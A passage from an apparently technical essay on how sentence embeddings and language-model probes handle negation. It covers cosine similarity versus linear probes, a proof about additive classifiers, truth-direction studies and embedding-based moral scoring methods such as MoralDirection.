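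The objection is sound but shows less than it seems to. The classifier used in Sentence-BERT's training had adjustable weights, so a contradiction only had to affect the embeddings in a way those weights could detect, even if the two embeddings stayed close together. The encoder also didn't have to learn how "not" changes a sentence's meaning, since recording that the word is present already helps a lot. *What you can cram into a single vector* cites a finding that a program which only checks for explicit negation words does well on SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs for entailment.

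### How two embeddings can be close and still easy to separate

A small calculation shows how both answers can be true at once. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that one direction in the space, p, records polarity, here simply whether the sentence affirms or denies. Everything else about the sentence lies along r, at right angles to p. Let polarity account for 4 per cent of the squared length. The component along p is then 0.2, because 0.2² = 0.04, and negation changes only its sign:

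u = √0.96 r + 0.2 p (affirmative)

v = √0.96 r − 0.2 p (negated)

Both embeddings have length 1, so their cosine is simply u · v:

cos(u, v) = 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92

These two sentences are very similar by the usual standards, but a probe that puts all its weight on p scores the first +0.2 and the second −0.2, so it can separate them perfectly, whatever their topic.

If negation flips the sign of components that make up a share s of an embedding's squared length and leaves the rest unchanged, the cosine between the embeddings of a sentence and its negation is 1 − 2s. Polarity would have to account for half of the squared length for the two embeddings to be at right angles.

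A paraphrase can easily score lower than the negation. If it keeps the polarity but uses different words, the rest of its embedding might have a cosine of only 0.85 with r. Its similarity to u would then be 0.96 × 0.85 + 0.04, or about 0.86, and a search for the sentence nearest to u would return the negation before the paraphrase.

The example is simpler than real embeddings because only polarity varies along p. If topic also moved sentences along p by about 0.3 in either direction, that variation would obscure the gap between +0.2 and −0.2. Whether a probe works therefore depends on how large the polarity signal is relative to other variation along p, which has to be measured.

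### Sentiment in eleven encoders

Moghadasi took such measurements for sentiment, using two collections of sentences from film reviews and eleven frozen encoders released between 2021 and 2026, the largest with about 4 billion weights. For each encoder, Moghadasi trained a linear probe on 4,000 labelled sentences to tell positive from negative.

To measure how far cosine similarity reflects an attribute, Moghadasi defines the Attribute Alignment Gap:

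AAG = (average cosine of pairs with the same label) − (average cosine of pairs with different labels)

If the gap is near zero, two positive reviews are on average about as similar as a positive and a negative one. In the worked example, with topics spread evenly over both polarities, the gap would be 0.04 − (−0.04) = 0.08, even though the probe makes no errors.

The table gives some of the results for SST-2, one of the collections. The retrieval score comes from ranking all the other test sentences by their cosine similarity to a given sentence. It would be 100 if sentences with the same polarity as the given one always came first, and about 50 if the order were random.

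| Encoder | Year | Probe accuracy | AAG | Retrieval score | Retrieval score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 2021 | 77.4% | 0.015 | 54.8 | 66.2 |
| E5-large | 2022 | 89.7% | 0.023 | 72.2 | 90.1 |
| mxbai-large | 2024 | 87.0% | 0.064 | 73.0 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 2025 | 91.3% | 0.029 | 64.3 | 90.3 |
| Harrier-0.6B | 2026 | 90.8% | 0.034 | 73.6 | 91.8 |

Probe accuracy improved considerably over five years of encoders, but the gap stayed between 0.003 and 0.064 across both collections, with no upward trend. Qwen3-Embedding-4B has the highest probe accuracy but only a middling retrieval score.

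The explanation is much the same as in the worked example. Cosine similarity adds up all the coordinates, so an attribute that accounts for only a small share of the variation between embeddings has little influence on the total. Moghadasi drew a line from the average embedding of the negative sentences to that of the positive ones and calculated what share of the total variation lies along it. The share was 2.4 per cent for MiniLM, 4.3 per cent for Qwen3-Embedding-4B and 6.7 per cent for E5-large. These are shares of the variation between sentences, not of the squared length of each embedding, so they are only roughly comparable to the 4 per cent in the example.

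I would not rely on the gap alone, though, and neither does Moghadasi, who notes that its scale differs between encoders.

The gap for topic was only 0.02 to 0.08 in the three encoders that Moghadasi tested, even though encoders learn from topical pairs and a probe easily recovers the topic of a news article. A gap of that size evidently doesn't stop an encoder from grouping texts by subject. The retrieval scores are better evidence than the size of the gap that cosine similarity neglects sentiment, since they measure the order in which sentences are returned.

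The same three encoders also produced results on offensive language and hate speech, which are closer to moral text. A probe on Harrier-0.6B scored 0.3 percentage points above always predicting the most common label for offensive language, and 1.6 points below it for hate speech. In both cases, the embedding seems to lack the information, at least in a form that a linear probe can use. High decodability for film reviews therefore does not guarantee high decodability for judgements about conduct.

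The gap between what cosine similarity shows and what a probe can decode also appears outside sentiment. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identified the persona in a conversation considerably better than nearest-neighbour comparison by cosine similarity did.

### Repairing the similarity measure, and the cost

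If the information is present but diluted, further training should be able to concentrate it without changing the encoder. Moghadasi did this with a head, a small network that turns the embedding into a new one with 128 coordinates. Training pulled sentences of the same polarity together and pushed sentences of opposite polarity apart. It used the same 4,000 labelled sentences and took seconds on an ordinary processor.

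Afterwards, sentiment accounted for 85.5 to 96.7 per cent of the variation, and retrieval scores rose by 10 to 26 points. Probe accuracy rose much less, by 1.4 to 5.8 points for the encoders released since 2022, and fell for MiniLM. One would expect this if the probe could already extract the information. A moral classifier with trained weights would therefore benefit less from such a repair than a search engine would.

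But the new embedding was worse at capturing general similarity. On a standard test of how well cosines match people's ratings of sentence similarity, E5-large's score dropped from 87.7 to 47.0, and the other two encoders tested lost about as much. Joining the new embedding to the old one, instead of replacing the old one, reduced the loss to between 2.4 and 12 points. Moghadasi did not compare the head with simpler methods, such as stretching the embedding along the probe's direction, so a simpler method may work as well.

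### From sentiment to negation

All of this concerns sentiment rather than negation. Film reviews usually express their polarity through words like "superb" and "dreadful", so a probe can do well by detecting those words, and its success doesn't show that it could detect a "not".

There is separate evidence that word vectors record the presence of "not". *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which classifiers detected whether a sentence contained "not" from the vector of another word in it. According to *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024), traces of "not" appear in the vectors of the negated verb, its subject and its object, and they are stronger for words inside the scope of the negation than for words outside it at the same distance from "not". These findings concern the vectors of single words, before pooling.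 Averaging the vectors could weaken the trace but is unlikely to remove it, because so many words share it.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) provides evidence from whole-sentence embeddings. Each test item has three candidate sentences that mix negations with antonyms, and only one means the same as the original. Choosing the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the original gave the right answer 59 per cent of the time on average across eight recent encoders, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Cao then multiplied each coordinate by a fixed weight, learned from 200 examples, and the average rose to 74 per cent. Reweighting cannot add information to an embedding, so the original embeddings must have contained more information about negation than the unweighted cosine similarity showed.

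The clearest demonstration comes from image search with CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in the same embedding space so that a caption can retrieve pictures by similarity. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP ranked pictures almost identically for captions of the form "a dog" and "no dog", with a correlation of 0.94. For the "no" captions, a picture without the object outscored a picture with it in only 11 per cent of comparisons. Because CLIP recognises the objects correctly about 88 per cent of the time, these errors show that the "no" had in effect dropped out.

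Alshehri and colleagues then subtracted the embedding of each object's name from the embedding of the same name preceded by "not". The differences pointed in broadly the same direction across objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. Ranking pictures along that direction alone put them in the right order 70 per cent of the time. CLIP had encoded the negation, but the object's name dominated the score.

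It is easier for an embedding to record that a sentence contains a "not" than to record what the "not" applies to, which is what the vignette about the badly dressed customer requires. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) tests for this with a probe. Each sentence has two verbs and one negation, as in "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", and the probe predicts whether a given verb is negated. Adverbs separate the "not" from its verb, and the test sentences use adverbs that never appeared in training, so the probe can't succeed by learning which words are adjacent. As a check, a probe on an average of fixed word vectors should score no better than chance.

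Cosine similarity poorly reflects which sounds a caption negates, at least in models that match captions to sounds. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that when two captions mentioned the same sounds but negated different ones, their embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.70 in one model and 0.90 in another.

### Whether the tests measure meaning or wording

The standard evidence that cosine similarity overlooks negation comes from comparing a sentence with its negation and with a paraphrase. One of Cao's examples is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost the same in meaning, yet with one encoder that pair had a cosine of 0.82, while the original and its negation had 0.94. Across a larger set of sentences, the negation was nearer to the original than an unrelated sentence was in 99 per cent of cases, and a close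 paraphrase was nearer than the negation in 77 per cent.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) has a more extreme case. A long sentence about grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available". Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, objects that comparisons like these confuse differences in meaning with differences in wording. A writer usually negates a sentence by adding a word and keeping the rest, but paraphrases it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's material, a reversed sentence shared about 72 per cent of the combined vocabulary with its original, and a full rewrite shared about 6 per cent. An encoder that responded to both wording and meaning could still place the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, because the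 paraphrase differs so much more in wording.

The remedy is to vary meaning and wording separately. Frias wrote four variants of each original, along the lines of this example for "Serve customers who are badly dressed":

| | Similar words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Serve customers who are poorly dressed | Give people in shabby clothes what they came to buy |
| Opposite meaning | Do not serve customers who are badly dressed | Turn away people in shabby clothes |

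A fair test compares the two cells within a column, which overlap with the original about equally. The naive test instead compares the top right cell with the bottom left one.

Frias scored nine encoder configurations on two tasks, for 18 comparisons. The score is the probability that a pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine than a pair with opposite meanings, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the encoder gets the order wrong every time. Under the naive design, the score was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 comparisons and never above 0.040. With overlap balanced, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815. The two strongest scored 0.79 to 0.90 at telling a reversal from a paraphrase with equally similar wording.

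So the choice of sentences produced the score of zero, which looks like a complete failure to detect negation or worse. Wording still influenced cosine similarity far more than meaning did. When Frias tested instead whether cosine similarity distinguished similar wording from different wording, every configuration scored at least 0.975.

The study is small, with ten pairs in each cell per task and one annotator, and most of its individual results could be due to chance. A language model generated the sentences, which are short instructions about software and clinical work. However, the argument about overlap doesn't depend on the sample, and it applies to Cao's figures. Adding "not" to the polar bear sentence keeps all seven of its words, while the paraphrase keeps only five.

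### Adding "not" and adding "the"

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) control the wording differently in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*. They insert one word into a sentence, either "not" or an article such as "the", and measure the cosine between the embeddings of the new sentence and the original. Both changes add a single word, but only "not" should alter the meaning much. Repeating this over a collection of sentences gives two curves, which they call concept separation curves, one for the cosines after adding "not" and one for those after adding an article. If an encoder responds to meaning, the overlap between the curves, which ranges from 0 to 1, should be small.

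The overlap varied widely across models and texts. A Dutch version of BERT had an overlap of 0.02 on short Dutch descriptions of job skills, which is almost complete separation, but 0.94 on full-length English sentences. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, ranged from 0.20 to 0.56. An MPNet encoder never went below 0.94, so its cosines after "not" were nearly indistinguishable from its cosines after "the". For the Dutch model and LaBSE, separation on Dutch web text was worse when the collection included longer sentences, where one extra word makes up a smaller part of the whole.

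The results call for caution because Keuren and colleagues insert the words at random positions. Many of the sentences are therefore ungrammatical, and a misplaced "not" may not negate anything. Some of MPNet's cosines were also close to −1 after the insertion of a single article. That would make it useless for comparing sentences, but the MPNet encoder in Cao's study matched people's similarity ratings about as well as the other encoders did. A different version of the model or a faulty set-up is a likelier explanation than a general weakness of MPNet. Because the curves depend on cosine alone, a large overlap doesn't rule out that a probe could find a trace of "not".

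### How far the claim holds

Sentence embeddings record whether a sentence contains a "not", but there is less evidence on whether they also record which part of the sentence the "not" applies to. When a program ranks ordinary sentences by cosine similarity, the ranking is largely insensitive to negation, because a denial usually shares most of its words with the sentence it denies. When the wording is balanced, cosine similarity does reflect negation to some extent, at least for the better encoders.

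None of these experiments used moral vignettes. Judging from the results on other kinds of text, Sentence-BERT probably placed "Not offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par" close to the same sentence without "Not", while still recording the difference in some small part of the embedding. A trained classifier doesn't depend on cosine similarity and could in principle have used that part, if it could also combine the negation with what was negated. But it had only about 40 training vignettes per category, whereas Moghadasi's sentiment probes needed 50 to 100 examples per category to approach their full accuracy, on a task with two categories instead of ten.

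## Why a simple classifier fails to reverse the verdict

A linear classifier could get the verdict wrong on "Not offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par" even if the embedding records both the offer of service and the "not" that applies to it. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the embedding's values, and addition is the wrong operation for negation. Averages of fixed word vectors always have this problem, but a contextual encoder such as Sentence-BERT has it only if it arranges the information in a particular way.

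1. "Not" must turn good acts bad and bad acts acceptable, so its effect on the score has to depend on the act.
2. The encoder stores the act and the negation as separate components, which it adds together.
3. Given such an embedding, a linear classifier adds the same constant for "not" in every sentence.

The classifier therefore can't reverse the verdict on both good and bad acts. The first premise is a simplification, since leaving a bad act undone is usually neutral, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The second premise is a claim about encoders that needs evidence, and the third is a mathematical fact.

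### The proof

Let v be +1 for a good act and −1 for a bad one, and let n be 1 if the vignette negates the act and 0 if it doesn't. If the embedding simply adds a component for v and a component for n, any weighted sum of its coordinates has the form

score = a·v + c·n + b

where a, b and c depend on the classifier's weights. A positive score means "good" and a negative one "bad".

| Vignette | v | n | Score | Required sign |
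|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a colleague | +1 | 0 | a + b | positive |
| Insulting a colleague | −1 | 0 | −a + b | negative |
| Not helping a colleague | +1 | 1 | a + c + b | negative |
| Not insulting a colleague | −1 | 1 | −a + c + b | positive |

The scores for "helping" and "not insulting" must both be positive, so their sum, c + 2b, must be positive. The scores for "insulting" and "not helping" must both be negative, and their sum is also c + 2b. The same sum can't be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights classifies all four phrases correctly.

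As with averaged word vectors, the result holds even if "not insulting" only has to come out neutral, since c would still have to be positive for "not insulting" and negative for "not helping". A richer description of the act doesn't help, because "not" shifts the score by the same amount however many coordinates the encoder devotes to the act. The same limit applies to the ten Chadwick categories. The classifier chooses between "charitable" and "uncharitable" by comparing two weighted sums, and the difference between them is itself a weighted sum.

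Training can only produce a compromise, which depends on the examples. Suppose the only negated vignettes in the training data describe good acts left undone. The weights a = 1, c = −2 and b = 0 then label every training example correctly, with +1 for "helping", −1 for "insulting" and −1 for "not helping". But "not insulting" gets −3, the lowest score of the four. If the only negated vignettes described bad acts instead, c = 2 would fit equally well, and "not helping" would get +3.

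If the training data contain equal numbers of both and are otherwise balanced, the two effects cancel and the best value for c is zero, so the classifier ignores "not". This would explain both misclassified vignettes, though "holding back" may not share a component with "not".

Adding a product term, d·v·n, lets the classifier reverse the verdict. With a = 1, b = c = 0 and d = −2, the score is v − 2vn, which gives +1, −1, −1 and +1 for the four vignettes in order. The reversal can also be partial. Changing c to −0.2 and d to −1.3 gives −0.5 for "not helping" and +0.1 for "not insulting", which is closer to how people judge omissions.

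Either a more flexible classifier or the encoder can compute the product of the negation and the act. If the encoder combines them and represents the result along a separate direction in the embedding, logistic regression can reverse the verdict by putting weight on that direction. BERT's architecture does not rule this out, so the argument that a simple classifier fails depends on whether encoders do this in practice.

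### Evidence that negation is a shared direction

If the second premise were exactly true, inserting "not" would move every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. CLIP, the image-search model, comes fairly close. A fixed shift is of little use in image search because it changes a picture's score by the same amount for "not a dog" as for "not a cat", whichever animal the picture shows. Alshehri and colleagues tried amplifying the part of the caption's embedding that the object names could not account for. This raised the share of correctly ordered comparisons from 12 to about 66 per cent for captions that negate one object. It didn't help with captions of the form "neither A nor B", because that part of the embedding mostly pointed the wrong way.

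Language models that generate text show a similar pattern. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied six of these models in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation and averaged the difference between the two sentences' vectors at one layer. They then added or subtracted this average direction while the model translated other sentences. Adding the English direction put a negation into 48 to 100 per cent of the translations, depending on the model and the source language, and subtracting it removed one from 77 to 99 per cent. Random directions usually had no effect. The directions from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82.

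One fixed vector can therefore negate many different sentences, which is broadly consistent with the second premise. But later layers seem to combine this vector with the sentence's content. When a model had translated a Chinese negation with a word such as "unwilling", subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 68 per cent of cases. A classifier that read the embedding at the point of intervention would have to combine the vector and the content itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested only translation and explicit negation of the verb, so the result may not extend to cues such as "refrain from".

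Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, traced this later stage with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In a middle layer of Gemma 3-12B, an openly available Google model, negation changed the last token's vector in nearly the same way for every question. The cosine similarity between each question's change and the mean change averaged 0.853. Later components suppressed the original answer and promoted another of the same kind, such as "Paris".

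Models often failed to reverse their answers when a question was negated. Across eight models, including current commercial ones, 37 to 71 per cent of the answers that were correct for the original question stayed the same for the negated one. The models were more likely to repeat answers they had given with more confidence. This would happen if negation shifted the output by a roughly fixed amount, enough to overturn a weak preference but not a strong one.

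However, a shared direction doesn't prove the second premise. About 73 per cent (0.853 squared) of the squared length of the change is common to all the questions, and the rest varies. Even a much smaller component can be enough for a linear classifier, as the worked example on cosine similarity showed. If the varying part reflects which act the "not" applies to, the classifier could use it.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found direct evidence that models combine "not" with the word it negates. They argue that negation doesn't fit an additive account, because "not" on its own provides no information about the answer. In the two language models they studied, early layers carry information about "not" to the word it negates. Middle layers then produce a vector for the whole phrase, such as "not gas", which raises the probability of "solid". They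 found signs of this in more than 80 per cent of their test sentences.

Yet the six models tested for accuracy gave the better answer to only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated prompts. Attention in the later layers favoured words associated with the negated term, such as "bird" after "An animal that cannot fly is a". Disabling that attention raised the best scores to between 64 and 69 per cent. A model can thus combine negation with content in its middle layers and still produce an output that doesn't reflect the negation.

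### Truth probes and negated statements

Factual statements are a cleaner test than moral vignettes because negation always reverses their truth. If v is +1 when the claim without "not" is true and −1 when it is false, a truth probe must produce exactly the four signs in the proof.

In an early study, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on affirmative statements using LLaMA 30B, a language model now long out of date. The probes judged new scientific facts with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy, but only 37 to 41 per cent on negated versions of such facts. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18 per cent, so the word had some effect, but not enough to reverse the verdict reliably. Adding the affirmative versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts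 to only 53 to 60 per cent.

They concluded that the probes had picked up something that merely correlates with truth. The additivity argument can't fully explain the failure, because these probes were small neural networks with hidden layers, which can compute products. But only about one in thirty of the training statements contained a negation, so the probes had little chance to learn how to use it.

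In *Probing Negation in Language Models*, Singh, Goel and colleagues studied a setup closer to Sentence-BERT's. They tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two encoders of about the same generation, and averaged the token vectors to get one embedding per sentence. A linear probe trained on 500 sentences detected "not" with 98 per cent accuracy. They then trained linear probes and small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on new affirmative and negated statements.

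| Training statements | Linear: affirmative | Linear: negated | Neural network: affirmative | Neural network: negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 affirmative | 78% | 26% | 79% | 25% |
| 7,000 affirmative | 82% | 23% | 85% | 19% |
| 1,000 of each | 64% | 64% | 75% | 78% |
| 7,000 of each | 68% | 66% | 85% | 85% |

Both kinds of probe fail on negated statements when trained only on affirmative ones, and more training data makes them slightly worse. The neural network succeeds when trained on both kinds of statement. The embedding must therefore contain the necessary information, but the linear probe can't use it well, and seven times as much data raises its accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. The second premise predicts this result.

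In the proof's simple model, if true and false statements are equally common, a linear classifier that beats chance on affirmative statements cannot exceed 50 per cent on negated ones. But the linear probe in the table beats chance on both, so these embeddings probably contain a weak trace of the combination, or some other irregularity that the probe uses.

The same encoders can combine negations well in a different task. Singh and colleagues joined each statement to a copy of itself, with or without a "not" in either half, and used a linear probe to predict whether the two halves contradicted each other. They contradict each other only if exactly one contains "not", so simple addition can't solve this problem either. The probe was 94 per cent accurate with RoBERTa and 98 per cent with DeBERTa. Encoders of that generation could therefore store such a combination in a form that a linear probe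 could read, but they didn't do it well for the truth of a single statement.

### Two directions for truth

In larger language models, a linear probe can succeed. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the earlier failures with two directions. They approximated the vector of a statement's last token as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Moving along t_G leads from false statements to true ones whether or not they contain a negation. Moving along t_P does so for affirmative statements, but leads from true to false for negated ones.

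The formula fits the proof, although Bürger and colleagues don't describe it this way. A negated statement is true when the claim inside it is false, so τ = v·p and therefore τ·p = v. The direction t_P thus encodes v, the content without the "not", while t_G encodes v·p, the product of content and negation. Since p = 1 − 2n, that product is v − 2vn, the score that solved all four cases. LLaMA3-8B had already computed this product in layer 12. Logistic regression trained on both affirmative and negated statements was about 95 per cent accurate on topics it had not seen.

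The formula also shows why training on affirmative statements alone is risky. When p is always +1, the two terms always occur together, and a typical linear probe will settle on the direction t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the score of a negated statement along that direction, measured from the topic's average, is

(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The probe therefore judges negated statements correctly only if t_G is longer than t_P. If t_P is longer, it systematically misjudges them, even though the same vector contains the information needed to judge them correctly.

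In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found both outcomes in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe at each of its 32 layers on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probe classified nearly all new affirmative statements correctly and nearly all negated ones incorrectly. In the middle layers, it classified both kinds correctly. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers t_G accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a general property of truth directions.

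The outcome also varies by model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models, which suggests that whether the result carried over to negated statements depended more on the language model than on the probe.

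The second premise is roughly true of some models and layers and false of others. Sentence-BERT averages the last layer of a model much smaller than any of these Llamas, so the RoBERTa results are probably a better guide to how it handles negation. Sentence-BERT's extra training on contradictions may have helped it combine negation with content, but those contradictions were between two sentences, and RoBERTa already did well on that task. Moral probes also have a harder task than truth probes, because the verdict on an omission depends on what was owed and can't be found just by reversing a fact.

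### The rival explanation: too few examples

Even if Sentence-BERT stored the right combination, the classifier trained on the Chadwick behaviours might not have found it. It had only about 40 training behaviours per category, and Xie and colleagues don't report how many are negated. If one in twenty were, a round of training would contain 20 negated behaviours, or two per category, and some of those would use cues such as "refuse to" instead of "not".

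The number of coordinates makes this worse, because even the smaller BERT's embeddings have nearly twice as many coordinates as there are vignettes in a round of training. This means some set of weights can almost always label every training vignette correctly, even with shuffled labels, so perfect training accuracy would not be evidence that the classifier had learned to handle negation. Many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and logistic regression usually favours small weights, which means relying on the strongest signals. In a moral vignette, these are likely to be the topic and words such as "snide". The training set has too few negated vignettes to correct this.

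Scarce data and the second premise imply different remedies. In the experiments on facts, adding negated examples was enough for logistic regression on LLaMA3-8B, where the model had already combined negation and content. With RoBERTa, the probe also had to be able to multiply. When examples are scarce, though, a product term adds another weight that the classifier has to learn from the same few negated vignettes.

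### Observations that would decide between the explanations

A classifier could fail on negated vignettes for any of three reasons. The embedding may lack information about the negation, it may represent both the act and the negation without combining them, or it may represent the combination but the classifier has seen too few examples to use it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could keep the encoder frozen and train probes on growing numbers of vignettes, half of them negated, with labels from people who had read each version.

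| Explanation | Probe for whether the judged act is negated | Linear classifier, as examples increase | Neural network, as examples increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Fails | Stays poor on negated vignettes | Stays poor on negated vignettes |
| Uncombined information | Succeeds | Levels off at a poor result | Becomes accurate |
| Too few examples | Succeeds | Becomes accurate | Becomes accurate |

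The probe in the second column has to detect what a "not" applies to, not just whether the word is present. The training data would also have to exclude every test act in both its affirmative and its negated form, since a neural network could otherwise memorise the verdict on each. All three explanations predict poor results from a few hundred vignettes, so the evidence has to come from how accuracy changes as the number of examples grows.

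Singh and colleagues' results for RoBERTa match the row for uncombined information, at least for facts. No study found so far makes this comparison with moral vignettes. If Sentence-BERT resembles RoBERTa in this respect, adding training vignettes alone would not have corrected the verdict on refusing service. But with so few vignettes, logistic regression might well have failed on the negated ones even if the encoder had combined negation and content perfectly.

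## Moral scores read from one direction in the embedding space

Some systems avoid the need for labelled vignettes, which are scarce, by computing a moral score from the geometry of the embedding space instead of training a classifier. They assume that an encoder trained on enough human writing will place acceptable and unacceptable conduct in different regions. The scores agree well with people's ratings of short phrases, but nothing in these methods ensures that the score changes correctly when a phrase is negated.

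### Asking the encoder a question

Jentzsch and colleagues introduced the Moral Choice Machine at a conference in 2019, and Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, extended it from single verbs to phrases such as "kill time". The method turns an action into a question, such as "Should I kill people?", and embeds the question and two possible answers. If q is the question, a is "Yes, you should" and b is "No, you should not", the score is

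bias = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

A positive score means the question lies closer to the "yes" answer. Because the wording of a question can affect the right answer, the method averages the scores from ten questions. Three begin with "Should I", "Shall I" and "May I". The other seven have the form "Is it … to", with "okay", "allowed", "recommended", "desired", "polite", "good behavior" or "exemplary" in the gap. Their answers are "Yes, it is" and "No, it is not".

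This needs no labelled vignettes, but it does need a negated answer. If all the embeddings have length 1, the formula simplifies to

bias = q · (a − b)

The score is therefore a weighted sum of the question's coordinates, as in logistic regression, except that the weights come from the difference between an affirmative answer, a, and a negative one, b. If the encoder places the two answers close together, that difference is short and every score is small. For example, if the cosine between a and b is 0.95, a − b has a length of about 0.32, so every score lies between −0.32 and 0.32. The published scores for phrases are much smaller, ranging from −0.061 for "eat animal products" to 0.036 for "greet my friend".

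Negated actions are also hard to score. "Should I not insult him?" shares the word "not" with the negative answer, which probably lowers the score whatever the action is. The correct score is unclear too, since a person who replies "No, you should not" may well mean that insulting him is wrong.

Schramowski and colleagues report that they confirmed the insensitivity to negation that Kassner and Schütze had found, but they give no scores for it. They give scores for a related fault, which appeared when they added pleasant adjectives to a harmful act.

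| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| harm people | −0.058 |
| harm good people | −0.035 |
| harm good and nice people | −0.026 |
| harm good, nice and friendly people | −0.021 |
| harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people | +0.019 |

Pleasant adjectives describing the victim raise the moral score of a harmful act, though few people would think that harming somebody becomes acceptable because the victim is funny. The encoder behind these scores begins by averaging word vectors, which makes this result likely, but a version with a contextual architecture gave only slightly different scores in the main experiments.

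### The MoralDirection procedure

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues dropped the answers and looked for a single direction in the embedding space that runs from bad conduct to good. Their method, MoralDirection, has five steps.

1. Choose 54 verbs, some positive ("smile"), some negative ("murder") and some in between ("go").
2. Insert each verb into the ten questions of the Moral Choice Machine.
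3. Encode the questions with Sentence-BERT and average the ten embeddings for each verb.
4. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Call this direction m, a vector of length 1.
5. Score any new phrase with embedding u as u · m, then divide by the largest absolute score, that of "kill people", so that scores run from about −1 to 1.

Principal component analysis uses no labels, but the result still depends on human judgement because people choose the verbs. When Schramowski and colleagues chose verbs at random, the scores correlated at best moderately with people's answers. The selected verbs also gave a clearer direction, which accounted for 25.6 per cent of the variation among those verbs, compared with 14.7 per cent on average for random sets.

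As a test of the scores, 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and 234 people online from ten countries answered 117 questions such as "Should I steal money?" The correlation between the scores and the proportion of "yes" answers was 0.78 for the first group and 0.79 for the second. The score depends on more than the verb, since "killing time" scored 0.4 and "killing people" −1.0. But context sometimes changed the score in ways that did not match people's judgements. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for "helping" alone, although both groups strongly approved of helping old people. The paper lists 26 phrases with their scores, and none of them contains a negation.

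A second test used 966 pairs of statements in which a small change makes one statement morally better than the other. In one pair, for example, somebody shoots at a paper target in one statement and at a person in the other. The direction gave the better score to the better statement in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Small changes in wording can therefore move the score the right way, at least when the new word has moral associations of its own. "Not" has no such associations, and the overall figure doesn't show how well the method did on pairs that differ only by a negation.

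In *Language Models have a Moral Dimension*, a 2021 draft of the same paper, Schramowski and colleagues acknowledged that BERT sometimes had trouble with negation. They suggested that using a different version of BERT or adding rules of logic might help.

### Why a direction found from verbs leaves negation out

Step 4 chooses m to spread out the 54 verbs as far as possible. All the questions are affirmative, and dropping the answers removed the last "not" from the procedure. Negation therefore has no effect on the choice of m, and the procedure does not determine how it should affect the score. If "not" moves an embedding by c, the score changes by c · m, which could be positive, negative or zero. If c is the same for every act, "not" shifts every score by the same amount, so it cannot reverse the verdict on both good and bad acts, as with any linear classifier.

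A direction found only from affirmative phrases can give negated phrases the wrong moral score, even if the encoder combines the "not" with the act. Many of the truth probes trained only on affirmative statements likewise misclassified negated ones.

The number of verbs also limits what the score can measure. The embeddings of 54 verbs can vary in at most 53 independent directions, while the larger BERT model used here produces embeddings with 1,024 coordinates. Since m is a combination of those directions, any effect of negation outside them does not change the score.

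The method could still work. An encoder that placed "not helping a colleague" close to "ignoring a colleague" could produce a sensible score even if the procedure used no negated phrases. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given encoder does this.

Adding negated verbs to the list would not be a reliable fix either. Suppose that half the phrases are negated, that good and bad acts are equally common in both halves, and that an embedding is the sum of ±a for the act and, if the phrase is negated, c for "not", with a and c at right angles. The variance along a is then ‖a‖², and the variance along c is ‖c‖²/4. If c is more than twice as long as a, the direction of greatest variation is c, and the "moral score" depends only on whether a phrase contains "not". A classifier trained on labels would lose accuracy by using this direction, but principal component analysis doesn't use labels,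 so it can't detect the error.

### High correlations in five languages

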